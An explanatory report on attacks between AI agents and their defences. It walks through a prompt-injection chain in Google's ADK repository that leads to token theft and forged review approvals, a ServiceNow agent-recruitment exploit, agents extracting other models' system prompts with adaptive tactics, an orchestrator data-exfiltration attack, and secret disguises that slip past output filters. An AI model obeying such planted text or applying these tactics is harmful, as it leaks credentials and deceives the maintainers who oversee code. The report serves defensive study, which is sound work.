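A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Google publishes its ADK repository on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to a public project by opening a pull request. Other people discuss and review the pull request, and a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, decides whether to merge it into the code. People can also open an issue, a post that reports a bug or requests a feature.

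An automated workflow is a series of steps that GitHub runs on a temporary computer when something happens, such as someone posting a comment. The steps can include an agent. A workflow usually has a token, which works like a password and lets software act on the repository.

The ADK repository had a triage agent that sorted incoming pull requests. Anyone could start it by opening a pull request. It had only three tools, which let it read, label and comment on a pull request. Another agent, based on Google's Gemini models, was meant for trusted people, who started it by posting a comment that began with its name. The rest of the comment became its prompt. The software first checked that the comment came from an account with a trusted status, such as member or collaborator.

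The triage agent posted its comments through an account called adk-bot. Google had set this up as an ordinary user account, not one of GitHub's special accounts for software, and had made it a collaborator. The triage agent therefore had the status needed to start the Gemini agent, even though it read text from strangers.

### How a stranger's text passed the check

The attack had four steps:

1. An outsider opens a pull request with a description that asks for a particular comment.
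2. The triage agent reads the description and posts the comment as adk-bot.
3. The software sees that a collaborator wrote the comment and starts the Gemini agent.
4. The Gemini agent receives the comment as its prompt and acts on it with its own tools and token.

In computer security, this pattern is called the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that acts on requests from others, and it is confused when someone gets it to use legitimate authority that they lack themselves. In a classic example, a shared program can write to a billing file that its users cannot touch. A user names that file as the place to save some output, and the program overwrites it. In the ADK repository, adk-bot had permission to start the Gemini agent, but the outsider who composed the comment did not.

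The comment reached the Gemini agent as a request from a collaborator, so training the agent to be wary of other agents would not have helped. The check correctly identified the account that posted the comment but did not establish whose text had shaped it.

The triage agent ignored Lisichkin's early attempts, apparently because its system prompt told it to apply the project's contributor guidelines. It complied when the request looked like a routine step under those guidelines. This fits the earlier evidence that models accept requests that look like work more readily than requests that look like attacks.

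### What Pillar demonstrated

Lisichkin ran the attack in Pillar's laboratory on a copy of the set-up. The Gemini agent responded to the planted comment by listing its tools, including one for running commands. Lisichkin first thought the agent had invented that tool, because the workflow was supposed to restrict it to certain GitHub functions. But the settings did not limit the agent's built-in tools, so an attacker could run commands and steal the workflow's token.

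The token could not change the project's code, but it could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews. Lisichkin planned a deception that used these permissions. An attacker would first earn a good reputation with genuine contributions, then submit a pull request that mixed a real fix with malicious code. Once someone had assigned a reviewer, the attacker would open a second pull request containing the injection. The hijacked Gemini agent would then alter the record of the first pull request so that a trusted person appeared to have requested an automated review and the code appeared to have passed it.

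The evidence for each step comes from different places:

| Step | Where it happened |
|---|---|
| Outside text controls the triage agent's comment | Google's repository, in another researcher's test |
| The triage agent's comment starts the Gemini agent | Pillar's copy |
| GitHub's automated account approves changes | Google's repository, after a collaborator requested a review |
| The agent creates a false record of approval | Pillar's copy |
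| A maintainer merges malicious code | Nowhere |

Together these are strong evidence that the path was open in Google's repository. They don't show how often the attack would have worked there, because Lisichkin gives no success rate. They also don't show that a maintainer would have believed the false record.

### The issue-fixing agent

Google added another pair of workflows the weekend after Lisichkin's discovery. One automatically analysed issues from the public. The other wrote code to fix an issue, but started only when a trusted person posted a specific command in a comment. The analysis workflow also posted as adk-bot, so a prompt injection in an issue could make it post that command and start the fixing workflow.

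Both workflows used the same agent program, which had a filter that allowed it to run only two programs, but one of those can launch others. The filter also did not check the contents of files the agent wrote, so an attacker could have the agent write a harmful script and then run it through a permitted program. Lisichkin says a video demonstration followed the whole chain, from an injected issue to the theft of adk-bot's token, but does not specify whether the recording used Google's repository or a copy.

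This attack was potentially more serious because the stolen credentials were more powerful. The workflow held adk-bot's long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud account. Lisichkin could not tell from public information whether the token allowed changes to the main code or how much the key could access.

An attacker could probably have stolen adk-bot's token and Google Cloud credentials without starting the fixing workflow. According to Lisichkin, the public analysis workflow already had them and ran the same program with the same weak filter. Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a similar result in another Google project, where an injection in a public issue led to broad control of a Google Cloud project through a leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools.

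### Google's repairs and its view of the severity

Lisichkin reported the attack on the Gemini agent on June 2, 2026, and the issue-fixing attack on June 5. Google accepted both reports. By July 9 it had strengthened the repository against the first attack, though Lisichkin gives no details of the changes. The workflows in the second report were gone by July 2, and Google confirmed that fix on July 21.

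Google's position is known mainly from its replies to Lisichkin, who reprinted one in full. In it, Google's bug bounty panel declined to pay for the June 2 report. The panel accepted that the report demonstrated the theft of a token, but noted that the attack "still requires a maintainer to take an action". Google does not pay for attacks on its software supply chain that depend on deceiving a person. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention.

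That is a reasonable view of the Gemini attack, in which nothing reached the code without a maintainer. It is less convincing for the issue-fixing attack, which Google considered less severe because outside code had to pass through an internal import and review. Neither step would have prevented the theft of credentials. Google confirmed that the stolen key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI models. The key belonged to a project used only for managing GitHub, which would have limited the damage. The panel had not decided on a reward for this report when Lisichkin published.

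No one has reported a real attack that used either path, but Lisichkin gave Google a log of other people's injection attempts in the repository, so outsiders were already testing its agents. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, classifies the case as an incident in which harm was "not merely potential". This contradicts Lisichkin's account, in which Google's safeguards prevented any compromise of the repository.

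### Was it the first case?

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. The company sells AI security products, so it benefits from being first. The press largely repeated the claim. Baba Aissa (2026) wrote in *Google touché par une première*, on the French site Numerama, that researchers had demonstrated the first such attack in real conditions, and dev.ua ran a similar story based on reporting by The Register.

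About nine months earlier, in November, The Hacker News (2025) had reported a close precedent. Aaron Costello of AppOmni, another security company, found that attackers could turn agents against one another in Now Assist, an AI product from ServiceNow, which makes software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work.

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can recruit each other when one cannot finish a task. Agents deployed to the same channel join the same team by default and can find one another. Costello set up one agent that summarised tickets and another that could read and change records, then created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's. The user planted an instruction in a ticket, and when an administrator had the first agent process it, that agent recruited the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the user's own ticket.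 In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user an administrator's role and sent records out by email. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during all of these tests.

This was also a confused deputy, but the authority came from the person who started the conversation. Now Assist agents normally act with that person's permissions, so the planted text gained the administrator's access. ServiceNow told Costello that the product was working as intended, and it clarified its documentation.

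Whether Pillar was first depends on what counts as a production case. Costello tested a commercial product, but deployed the agents for the test. Pillar found a vulnerable arrangement in a repository that Google was using, but ran the full attack on a copy. Pillar may therefore have published the first example found in an organisation's working system. It was not the first to show that one agent in a deployed product could be used against another, and neither company reported an attack on a live system. AppOmni had its own commercial reason to seek publicity, because on November 19 it had launched a product to protect ServiceNow agents (AppOmni, 2025).

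### Which control would have broken the chain

If the triage agent had posted through a separate account without collaborator status, the existing check would have rejected its comment, and the comment would not have triggered the Gemini agent. An unnamed expert quoted by dev.ua argues that this change alone would have prevented most of the attack. Google Cloud similarly recommends that its customers give every agent a unique identity. The new account would also need to stay off the list of trusted accounts, since otherwise its comments could still trigger the Gemini agent.

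Narrower permissions for the triage agent would have helped less, since it could already do little except label and comment. In June 2025, Willison highlighted a stricter rule from a paper on agent design, under which text from an untrusted source must never be able to trigger a consequential action. Even posting a comment can be consequential, because a comment can start another agent. A developer who applies the rule therefore has to consider what each action can set off elsewhere in the system.

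Limits on the privileged agents would have reduced the damage. An attacker could not have extracted the Gemini agent's token so easily if the agent had lacked a command-line tool. Lisichkin considers a strict list of permitted tools decisive, but the issue-fixing agent had such a list for its commands and an attacker could get around it. Keeping powerful credentials out of any workflow that reads public text would have been more reliable, because a hijacked agent would then have had no such credentials to steal.

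Better detection of injections would have made both attacks harder, but Google Cloud acknowledges that filters and training against attacks do not completely eliminate the risk. Two weeks after Pillar's disclosure, Saboo and Dong (2026) warned in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that perimeter security cannot show how an agent behaves once it is inside. The account check was a perimeter defence, and after adk-bot's comment had passed it, nothing checked whether the Gemini agent's actions matched what a real collaborator had wanted.

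Human approval was the control that protected the ADK code from the Gemini attack. It works best when it comes before a specific action. Costello recommends that ServiceNow customers require a person to approve each use of a tool that changes records or sends email, and that they put weak and powerful agents in separate teams. If an administrator had had to approve the ticket agent's first attempt to copy restricted data, reading the request carefully would have exposed the attack.

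The maintainer in Lisichkin's scenario had a harder task, because the attack aimed to corrupt the comments, labels and reviews that a maintainer uses to decide whether code is safe. A hurried maintainer might have approved unsafe code in good faith. Requiring a review from a named person, through an account that no agent can use, would have made the false record much less useful to the attacker. But it would not have protected the credentials in the issue-fixing workflow, which an attacker could take before anyone reviewed the code.

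## Agents that extract other models' system prompts

An agent can recover another model's system prompt by questioning it, without special access. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, began with an informal test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5. They asked it for its own system prompt and those of its subagents. It disclosed its own at once, but the subagents refused. The researchers then told Claude Code to try extraction tactics, and it persuaded the subagents to disclose theirs too. Claude Code sent these requests through the channel it needs for delegating work to its subagents.

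### What a system prompt gives away

Claude Code's prompt for the subagent that explores a project prohibited creating, changing or deleting files. The main agent's prompt set out which kinds of security work the agent should support, such as authorised testing, and which it should refuse. Someone who knows which kinds are allowed can word a request to fit one of them.

Other examples appear in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. A bank's chatbot might have a prompt that states the daily transaction limit and the largest loan a customer can have. Other prompts describe which users have administrator rights.

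### Three ways to leak the same instructions

Nayan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of leakage. Verbatim leakage reproduces the prompt word for word, near-verbatim leakage makes small changes, and semantic leakage conveys the meaning in other words. For example, a travel assistant might have this invented system prompt: "You are a travel assistant. Recommend partner hotels first. Never offer a discount above 15%."

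| Leak | The assistant's answer | Longest run of words shared with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | You are a travel assistant. Recommend partner hotels first. Never offer a discount above 15%. | 15 (all of it) |
| Near-verbatim | You are a travel assistant. Recommend our partner hotels first. Never offer discounts above 15%. | 6 |
| Semantic | I plan trips, list hotels we work with before others, and cut prices by fifteen per cent at most. | 1 |

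A check for the complete prompt catches only the verbatim leak. A check for any five consecutive words from the prompt also catches the near-verbatim leak. Both miss the semantic leak, which reveals just as much to a customer or competitor. Reducing the match from five words to one would catch it, but would also block every answer that mentions hotels.

To compare meanings, researchers use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The similarity of texts *A* and *B*, with embeddings *e_A* and *e_B*, is

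sim(*A*, *B*) = (*e_A* · *e_B*) / (‖*e_A*‖ ‖*e_B*‖)

A score near 1 means the texts are closely related. There is no natural threshold for a leak, and two texts on the same subject can score highly without one revealing the other.

Some automatic measures score a false copy of a prompt above an accurate one. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise the meetings. A copy that told the agent to refuse each step scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which rewards shared words in the same order, while an accurate copy in different words scored 27. BERTScore, which compares the meanings of individual words, also scored the false copy higher. Li and colleagues therefore added a measure of the share of a prompt's structural keywords (its tool names, special terms and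 constraints) that an attack recovers.

### How the agent learns

Zheng and colleagues gave their agent 28 tactics, half of which take a single message and half several turns. Some disguise the request, while others apply social pressure. For each attempt, the agent chooses a tactic, writes the messages, reads the replies and records whether the tactic worked on that target. People wrote the list and it never changes, so the agent learns only which tactics to use.

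It chooses by a rule called Upper Confidence Bound, which balances tactics that have worked against tactics it has hardly tried. The score for tactic *s* is

UCB(*s*) = *r_s* + √2 × √(ln *N* / *n_s*)

where *r_s* is the tactic's success rate so far, *n_s* is the number of times the agent has tried it, and *N* is the number of attempts with all tactics. Suppose that after ten attempts one tactic has worked six times out of eight and another once out of two. The first scores 0.75 + 0.76 = 1.51 and the second 0.50 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the agent tries the second next, despite its worse record.

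In the main experiment, the agent had 20 attempts per model, but it had little to learn because its first attempt met the researchers' standard for success on 85% of the models.

Learning mattered more in a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known system prompt. With five attempts, the learning agent's best answer had a similarity of 0.867 to the original. Choosing tactics at random took ten attempts to reach that level. With three attempts, however, the learning agent scored 0.756, below the 0.801 of an agent that made a plain request without tactics. A fixed catalogue of handwritten requests also clearly beat the learning agent on two of four models, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Flash. The learning agent did slightly better on GPT-4o, the hardest of the four.

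### Agreement in place of accuracy

The 41 models in the main experiment came from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Twelve were closed, 23 had downloadable weights, and six were versions that other developers had trained further. Zheng and colleagues did not have the original system prompts for most of these models, so they checked whether the extracted answers were consistent. They measured how similar the answers were when they repeated one tactic and when they used different tactics, then averaged the two scores. They counted an average of at least 0.7 as a successful extraction.

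All 41 models passed. With a threshold of 0.80, 30 would have passed, and with 0.85 only 19.

Agreement shows that a model describes itself consistently, but the description need not come from a hidden prompt. A model may have learned in training to say that it values honesty and declines illegal requests. Some of these models may have had no hidden prompt, because the experiment reached them through programming interfaces, where the customer usually supplies the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's chat app prompts do not apply to its programming interface. Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles to the agent but denied having a document it could quote, and the study still counted this as an extraction.

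The content of the answers also casts doubt on whether the models revealed real prompts. Only Grok 4.1 Fast supplied actual prompt text. Another 12 models gave detailed rules and priorities, and the remaining 28 gave little beyond their identity and general guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. Eleven models named the wrong developer in at least some answers, which a prompt from their real developer would be unlikely to tell them to do. The experiment shows that all 41 models will describe their rules to a persistent agent, but the number that revealed a real hidden prompt is unknown and could be much smaller.

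The method works when there is a prompt to find. The agent's version of Grok's instructions had a similarity of 0.89 to the text that xAI, Grok's developer, has published. Its version of one Claude Code subagent's prompt scored 0.94 against the text in the program's files. For two coding agents with public source code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, the scores were 0.872 and 0.671. In controlled conversations, answers that agreed more with each other were also more similar to the original prompt (a correlation of 0.94). But those models all had a prompt, so the result does not show what agreement means for a model without one.

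### What the defences achieved

To test defences, Zheng and colleagues gave four models system prompts that the researchers knew. They compared no defence with a plain request not to share the prompt, and with a longer instruction that listed the agent's tactics and told the model how to respond. These are the similarities between the extracted and original prompts:

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | List of tactics |
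|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the average similarity score by 6.0%, though the score rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. The list of tactics lowered the average by 18.4%. That figure is a relative fall in similarity, not the share of attacks the defence stopped.

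The true effect may be larger than 18.4%, because a model that reveals nothing would still score above zero. If an unrelated set of AI guidelines scored 0.4, for example, the fall from 0.719 to 0.587 would be a 41% drop in the similarity above that baseline. The baseline is probably fairly high here, because the researchers based the test prompts on their earlier extractions and included standard principles such as safety and honesty. A model could therefore refuse to disclose its prompt, talk about its values in general, and still appear to have leaked some of it.

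A test by Li and colleagues on GPT-4o supports this reading. They added a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, then repeated their extraction attack, which they had not designed to get around a defence. Similarity fell from 81.4% to 72.6%, while the share of structural keywords recovered fell from 49.9% to 14.6%. The instruction hid most of the specific details but left the general meaning exposed. Zheng and colleagues measured only the general meaning, which helps explain why the same kind of defence looked almost useless in their results.

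### A known secret in 363 models

Planting a secret in a system prompt ensures that there is something to find. In a project called Nevan, described in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) put a random 16-character code into the system prompt of each model they tested, with strict instructions never to reveal it. A human researcher steered the attacking agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Software hid the code from the agent so that the agent could not carry the answer from one target to the next. The researchers counted a model as leaking only if the exact code appeared in one of its replies.

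The code leaked from 296 of 363 models, or 82%. Excluding the 17 models that could not take part, for reasons such as producing only audio, the share was 86%. A model counted as leaking the code if it did so once, however many earlier attempts had failed.

Most of the leaks took little ingenuity:

| Stage of the campaign | New models that leaked |
|---|---|
| Tactics prepared in advance | 234 |
| Tactics drawn from published research | 2 |
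| Agent working alone for about 5.5 hours | 59 |
| Agent steered by a researcher, in more than 2,700 conversations | 1 |

Many of the successful requests asked the model to rework its instructions, often in another language, instead of asking for the secret. French accounted for 119 of the leaks, but the researchers tried it first, so this does not show that French works better than other languages.

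The 50 models that never leaked the code included most of the newest ones from the leading American companies, among them Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The somewhat older Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did leak it. Newer models were not always more resistant, since GPT-5.1 leaked the code and its predecessor GPT-5 did not. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues stress that a model that never leaked the code may still fail against other tactics. The "eight in ten" figure describes a catalogue with many small and specialised models, including some for role-play, and not the models that most people use.

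### Long prompts and hidden output

Li and colleagues found that extraction gets harder in more realistic conditions. They assembled 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity, from about 100 tokens for a simple persona to more than 4,000 for some real commercial products. A basic extraction attack on GPT-4o recovered less as the level rose. Longer prompts also contained more tools and more complicated logic, and the fourth level added defences, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of length. The attack was also weaker when software showed the attacker only the model's final answer, without its reasoning or tool calls.

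The paper's own attack rebuilds a prompt section by section. It starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains, and uses the gaps between the template and each reply to choose the next question. On the chatbot, it reached an average similarity of 75% and recovered 31% of structural keywords, compared with 50% and 17% for direct requests.

They also attacked six agents that operate phones, web browsers and computers. They placed the requests in visible text on web pages, so the attacks were prompt injections and the attacker never had to talk to the agent. The attacks recovered 4% to 77% of structural keywords, while rival methods usually recovered none.

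### Why the results differ

Most of the contrast comes from what each study counted as a leak:

| | What the attack had to recover | Original text known | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | A consistent description of the model's instructions | Rarely | 41 of 41 models |
| Zoppi Serpa and colleagues | An exact 16-character code, once | Always | 296 of 363 models |
| Li and colleagues | As much of a whole prompt as possible | Always | 31% of structural keywords on GPT-4o |

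Extracting one short string, such as a password, from a short prompt is much easier than reconstructing a complete commercial prompt with 4,000 tokens of rules. In Nevan, the agent could also read the model's full reply, which it couldn't do with a product that hides its intermediate output.

The studies' different results for hidden secrets are harder to explain. Zheng and colleagues originally planned to hide keys and tokens in their test prompts, but dropped the idea partly because these "proved impractical to extract". Yet the Nevan code leaked from GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the four models in Zheng's defence tests. The most likely reason is that the requests differed. Zheng's agent mostly got models to describe their instructions, and a description would normally leave out a string of random characters. Many Nevan requests had the model reproduce the text in altered form with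 the code intact. A model might also be less likely to reveal something labelled as a key than an unexplained code. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

### Should a system prompt be secret?

Nayan, Li and their colleagues treat system prompts as property worth protecting from competitors and attackers. Li and colleagues also argue that a leaked prompt helps with further attacks. They report that a prompt injection against GPT-4o succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% of the time with one extracted by their method.

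That increase overstates the value of the stolen text, because the researchers also changed the wording of the injection when they added the extracted prompt. One rival method recovered almost no structural keywords, yet its output still raised the success rate to 41%, so much of the gain apparently came from something other than accurate knowledge of the prompt.

OWASP takes the opposite view, that a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" and should not serve as a security control. It argues that disclosure does little harm by itself. If a leak reveals a password or lets someone exceed a spending limit, the mistake was putting the password in the prompt or relying on the model to enforce the limit. Attackers can also work out many of the rules by using the product. OWASP widened the category in its next list, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM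 Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) dates to August 4. The category is now called Hidden Context Exposure, according to Akamai, which sells internet security services.

Efforts to keep system prompts secret are already failing. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues cite public collections of system prompts from more than 30 commercial AI products, and an earlier study in which 92.2% of 14,904 custom versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable to extraction. Companies also differ in how much they publish. xAI has published Grok's prompt, while Anthropic publishes one version of its core chat prompt for each current model and keeps other versions private.

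OWASP is clearly right about passwords and keys. One leak is enough to cause harm, and the model never needs to see them because ordinary software can hold them and use them on its behalf. Limits on what users may do also belong in software. If the travel company's booking system rejects any discount above 15%, a customer who learns the limit still cannot get 20%.

Enforcing the limit does not stop the customer from holding out for the full 15%, though. To keep the limit secret, the company could leave the number out of the prompt and have the assistant use a pricing program to check whether each offer is acceptable. A customer might still find the limit by making many offers, but the program could restrict how many it considers.

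Protection is easiest to justify in the design of the prompt itself. A plain instruction not to reveal the prompt takes almost no effort to add and, in Li's test, hid many of the details that a competitor would want. It is a reasonable precaution as long as nothing dangerous depends on it. Monitoring users' questions is less well suited to stopping agents like Zheng's. Nayan's detector checks each question separately but analyses patterns across a conversation only after 30 related questions, and Zheng's agent usually needed one attempt. The detector also checks only what users send, so it would miss an orchestrator questioning its own subagents.

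In a system of several agents, the developer can limit how much any one prompt reveals. OWASP recommends using separate agents, each with the fewest privileges it needs, when tasks require different levels of access. Developers can divide instructions the same way. If the web reader's prompt in the Lisbon example doesn't mention discounts, an attacker can't extract the discount limit from it through a hostile web page or a hijacked planner. This fails if the planner copies its own instructions into each task, or if the software forwards them to another model, as Anthropic's advisor tool does.

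## Output filters and secrets passed along a chain of agents

Dividing instructions among agents limits what any one of them can reveal. An output filter instead checks what a model has written before a person sees it, another agent reads it or software acts on it. It can look for a password in that text without having to identify whether the attacker used persuasion, forged reasoning or a request from another agent.

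A filter that runs earlier can prevent more, but it works from less text. In the Lisbon example, a filter on the final answer checks only the report the writer sends to the traveller. If the web reader had copied a secret into its notes, the planner and the writer would have read it before the filter ran, and either could have sent it elsewhere. A filter at each handover would check the notes before the planner received them. A filter that runs during generation checks each token as the model produces it, so it can stop a password after the first few characters.

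### How private data leaves through an orchestrator

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a system where a filter on the final answer would have been in the wrong place. An orchestrator took employees' questions and delegated work to two subagents, one that searched a personnel database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private table that included social security numbers. The database agent could reach the private table only if the person asking had permission, so an attacker without permission could not get the numbers by asking for them, however they worded the request.

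The attacker instead planted text in the public table and waited for an employee with permission to ask an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in. A successful attack then had four steps:

1. The database agent read the planted text along with the data it needed.
2. It obeyed the text and retrieved the private numbers, using the employee's permission.
3. It returned the numbers to the orchestrator with a request to send them to an outside address.
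4. The orchestrator passed the request to the email agent, which sent the message.

The access control worked as designed throughout. As in Google's ADK repository, a stranger's text borrowed the authority of someone trusted.

Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025 in six settings, which combined three database sizes with attackers who did or did not know the database's layout. They ran each model 500 times in every setting and counted a run as a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address.

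| Model running all the agents | Queries per successful theft |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 in one setting, no thefts in the other five |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts |

Even o4-mini's rate of 1 in 500 could matter in a busy office. If 100 employees with permission each made one query a day that involved the planted text, the chance of at least one theft within five days would be 1 − (1 − 1/500)^500, or about 63%.

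Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the planted text as suspicious. But when it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the subagents, an attack succeeded once in every 6 to 16 queries. Naik and colleagues explain that GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator received no sign of an attack. This is a good reason to check outputs, because the stolen numbers had to stay intact to be useful, and a filter could have looked for them in a reply about someone's department.

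Naik and colleagues recommend a monitor or filter at every step but did not test one. Such a check would need more than a list of who may see what, because the employee was entitled to see the numbers. The signs of an attack were that nobody had asked for the numbers and that they were being sent to an outside address.

### Watching for secrets during generation

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) describe a filter in *PRISM* that acts while the model is still writing. They tested it on a chain of four agents: a planner, a researcher, a coder and an executor. Each ran a different small open model, and each added its output to a shared record that the later agents read in full. If the researcher copied a password from a settings file into the record, the coder and the executor received it too, whether or not they needed it.

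The risk of a leak grows with each agent that reads the secret. If two later agents each repeat it 30% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one does is 51%. In 2,000 tasks written to provoke leaks, the final output contained a secret 71.2% of the time without a defence. The rate was 70.4% for mostly innocent requests and 73.5% for explicit attempts to get credentials, so sharing context apparently mattered more than the attacker's pressure.

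PRISM relies on the fact that a model copying a password is unusually certain about what comes next. Many words could continue an ordinary sentence, but only one sequence of characters continues a particular key. Entropy measures this uncertainty:

*H* = −Σ_*v* P(*v*) log P(*v*)

where P(*v*) is the probability the model gives to each possible next token *v*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when every token is equally likely.

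At each token, PRISM combines 16 signals, scaled from 0 to 1, into a risk score:

*r* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *f* + *b*)))

Here *f* is the list of signals, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* (−2.195) come from training. The largest weights are on text formatted like an identifier (0.883), probability concentrated on a few tokens (0.778) and low entropy (0.554). Seven signals have a weight of zero, including three meant to track whether the model was drawing on public, private or system text.

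PRISM lets a token through if the score is below 0.30, masks it between 0.30 and 0.60, and stops the output at 0.60 or above. With every signal at zero, the score is 0.10. If the three signals with the largest weights rise to 1, the score reaches about 0.51 and PRISM masks the token. If the agent has also just used a tool, and the most likely next tokens look like parts of a credential, the score can rise to 0.63 and PRISM stops the output.

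The researchers compared PRISM with an instruction in the prompt and with several filters that check finished text:

| Defence | Tasks that leaked | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | None |
| Presidio, a scanner for personal data | 65.8% | 13.7 ms |
| TruffleHog, a scanner for credentials | 64.2% | 4.0 ms |
| Simple rule-based filter | 63.1% | 2.5 ms |
| Second model as judge | 63.1% | 1,849 s |
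| Instruction in the prompt | 49.3% | 1,795 s |
| detect-secrets, a scanner for credentials | 43.3% | 3.3 ms |
| Classifier trained on features of the text | 19.2% | 7.2 ms |
| Classifier that labels each token | 15.0% | 19.9 ms |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 5.5 ms |

The judge's results are hard to believe. They match the rule-based filter's on every overall measure and at every level of pressure, and half an hour per task is far longer than a model normally needs to read a short text. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about judge models.

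PRISM's figures also conflict. The paper reports that 89.3% of tasks passed through unmodified. But if 71.2% of tasks leak without a defence, a filter that prevents every leak has to change roughly that many, leaving only about 29% untouched. PRISM's scores were in the range for stopping the output on 67.9% of tasks, which fits the 29% figure much better.

Tapwal and colleagues report a recall of 0.712 for PRISM, although it let no leaks through. Recall is normally the share of leaks that a filter catches, and they explain the discrepancy by saying that theirs counts suspicious passages, not whole tasks. However, for eight of the nine defences, the reported recall equals the fall in the share of tasks that leaked. They seem to have divided the number of prevented leaks by all 2,000 tasks, including those with no leak to catch. If so, PRISM caught every leak and the token-labelling classifier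 caught 79%.

PRISM adds almost no delay, but its false alarms may interrupt a good deal of work. How many it raises is the most important uncertainty for a developer. The paper reports no false alarms, yet 30.8% of the tasks that did not leak scored between 0.65 and 0.75, above the threshold at which PRISM stops the output. In a separate test on 200 tasks, about one alarm in seven was false.

It is also unclear to what extent PRISM detects copying. When the researchers traced a small set of tasks through the chain, 18 of PRISM's 25 first interventions came at the planner, before any agent had retrieved a secret. They regard this as early warning, but the planner had nothing to copy yet, so the score must have responded to something else, perhaps the suspicious wording of the task. Entropy alone was a weak predictor of leaks. It averaged 0.094 (out of a maximum of 1) in outputs that leaked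 and 0.183 in outputs that didn't, with a standard deviation of 0.14 in both groups.

A version of PRISM that used only the text, without the model's probabilities, let secrets through in 1.4% of cases in the 200-task test. This makes the method more practical, because companies that sell access to closed models do not always provide those probabilities. It also suggests that PRISM relies mainly on familiar text patterns to catch leaks.

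### Secrets that a model can paraphrase

A system prompt can leak without being copied exactly, unlike a password, which is useless if one character is wrong. Nayan and colleagues show how this affects output filters in tests of prompt extraction against four small open models. They compared AdvGuard, their detector of suspicious questions, with two defences that check outputs. The first deletes text that matches the system prompt. The second, PromptKeeper, applies a statistical test to each response and, if it finds signs of leakage, has the model answer again with a dummy system prompt.

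| Defence | Answers containing the whole prompt | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% to 98% | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Deleting matching text | 9% to 33% | 0.33 to 0.63 |
| PromptKeeper | 0% to 3% | 0.01 to 0.22 |
| AdvGuard | 1% to 9% | 0.02 to 0.25 |

Each range covers two automated attacks on the four models. Deleting matching text removed most of the exact copies but left much of the meaning. PromptKeeper did about as well as AdvGuard. Checking the response has an advantage in a chain of agents, because a response filter could catch the web reader disclosing its prompt after a hostile page had asked for it. AdvGuard would miss this. However, PromptKeeper needs access to the protected prompt and statistics from the model's generation. AdvGuard needs neither and takes about 33 milliseconds per question.

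### Three filters in a row

When a secret has to pass through several agents, a developer has several chances to catch it. Suppose there are three handovers, each with a filter that catches 90% of leaks. If the filters make independent mistakes, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of leaks get past all three. If all three filters miss the same leaks, 10% get through.

A partly shared blind spot is nearly as bad. Suppose 5% of leaks take a form that none of the filters can recognise, and their other mistakes are independent. Each filter still catches 90% of leaks overall, but about 5% get past all three. Improving the filters' performance on the other 95% would barely reduce that share.

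Tapwal and colleagues disguised secrets in eight ways and found what looks like a weakness shared by the three scanners and the rule-based filter. Each had detected between 61% and 99% of the undisguised secrets, but only 4.1% when a space was added after every fourth character. A developer who put one of these four products at each of four handovers would have gained very little protection against this disguise. The judge model had different weaknesses. Its detection rate rose to 68% with the same disguise but fell to 1% when dots separated the characters.

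PRISM detected at least 95.9% of the secrets under every disguise. However, the researchers seem to have altered the text after the models wrote it, which would leave the probabilities recorded during generation unchanged. A model that encoded a secret as it wrote might produce different signals.

Adding filters also adds false alarms. If each of three filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, together they will stop 5.9% of harmless tasks. Filters that differ enough to avoid a shared blind spot will probably also block different harmless messages.

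### Advice instead of a block

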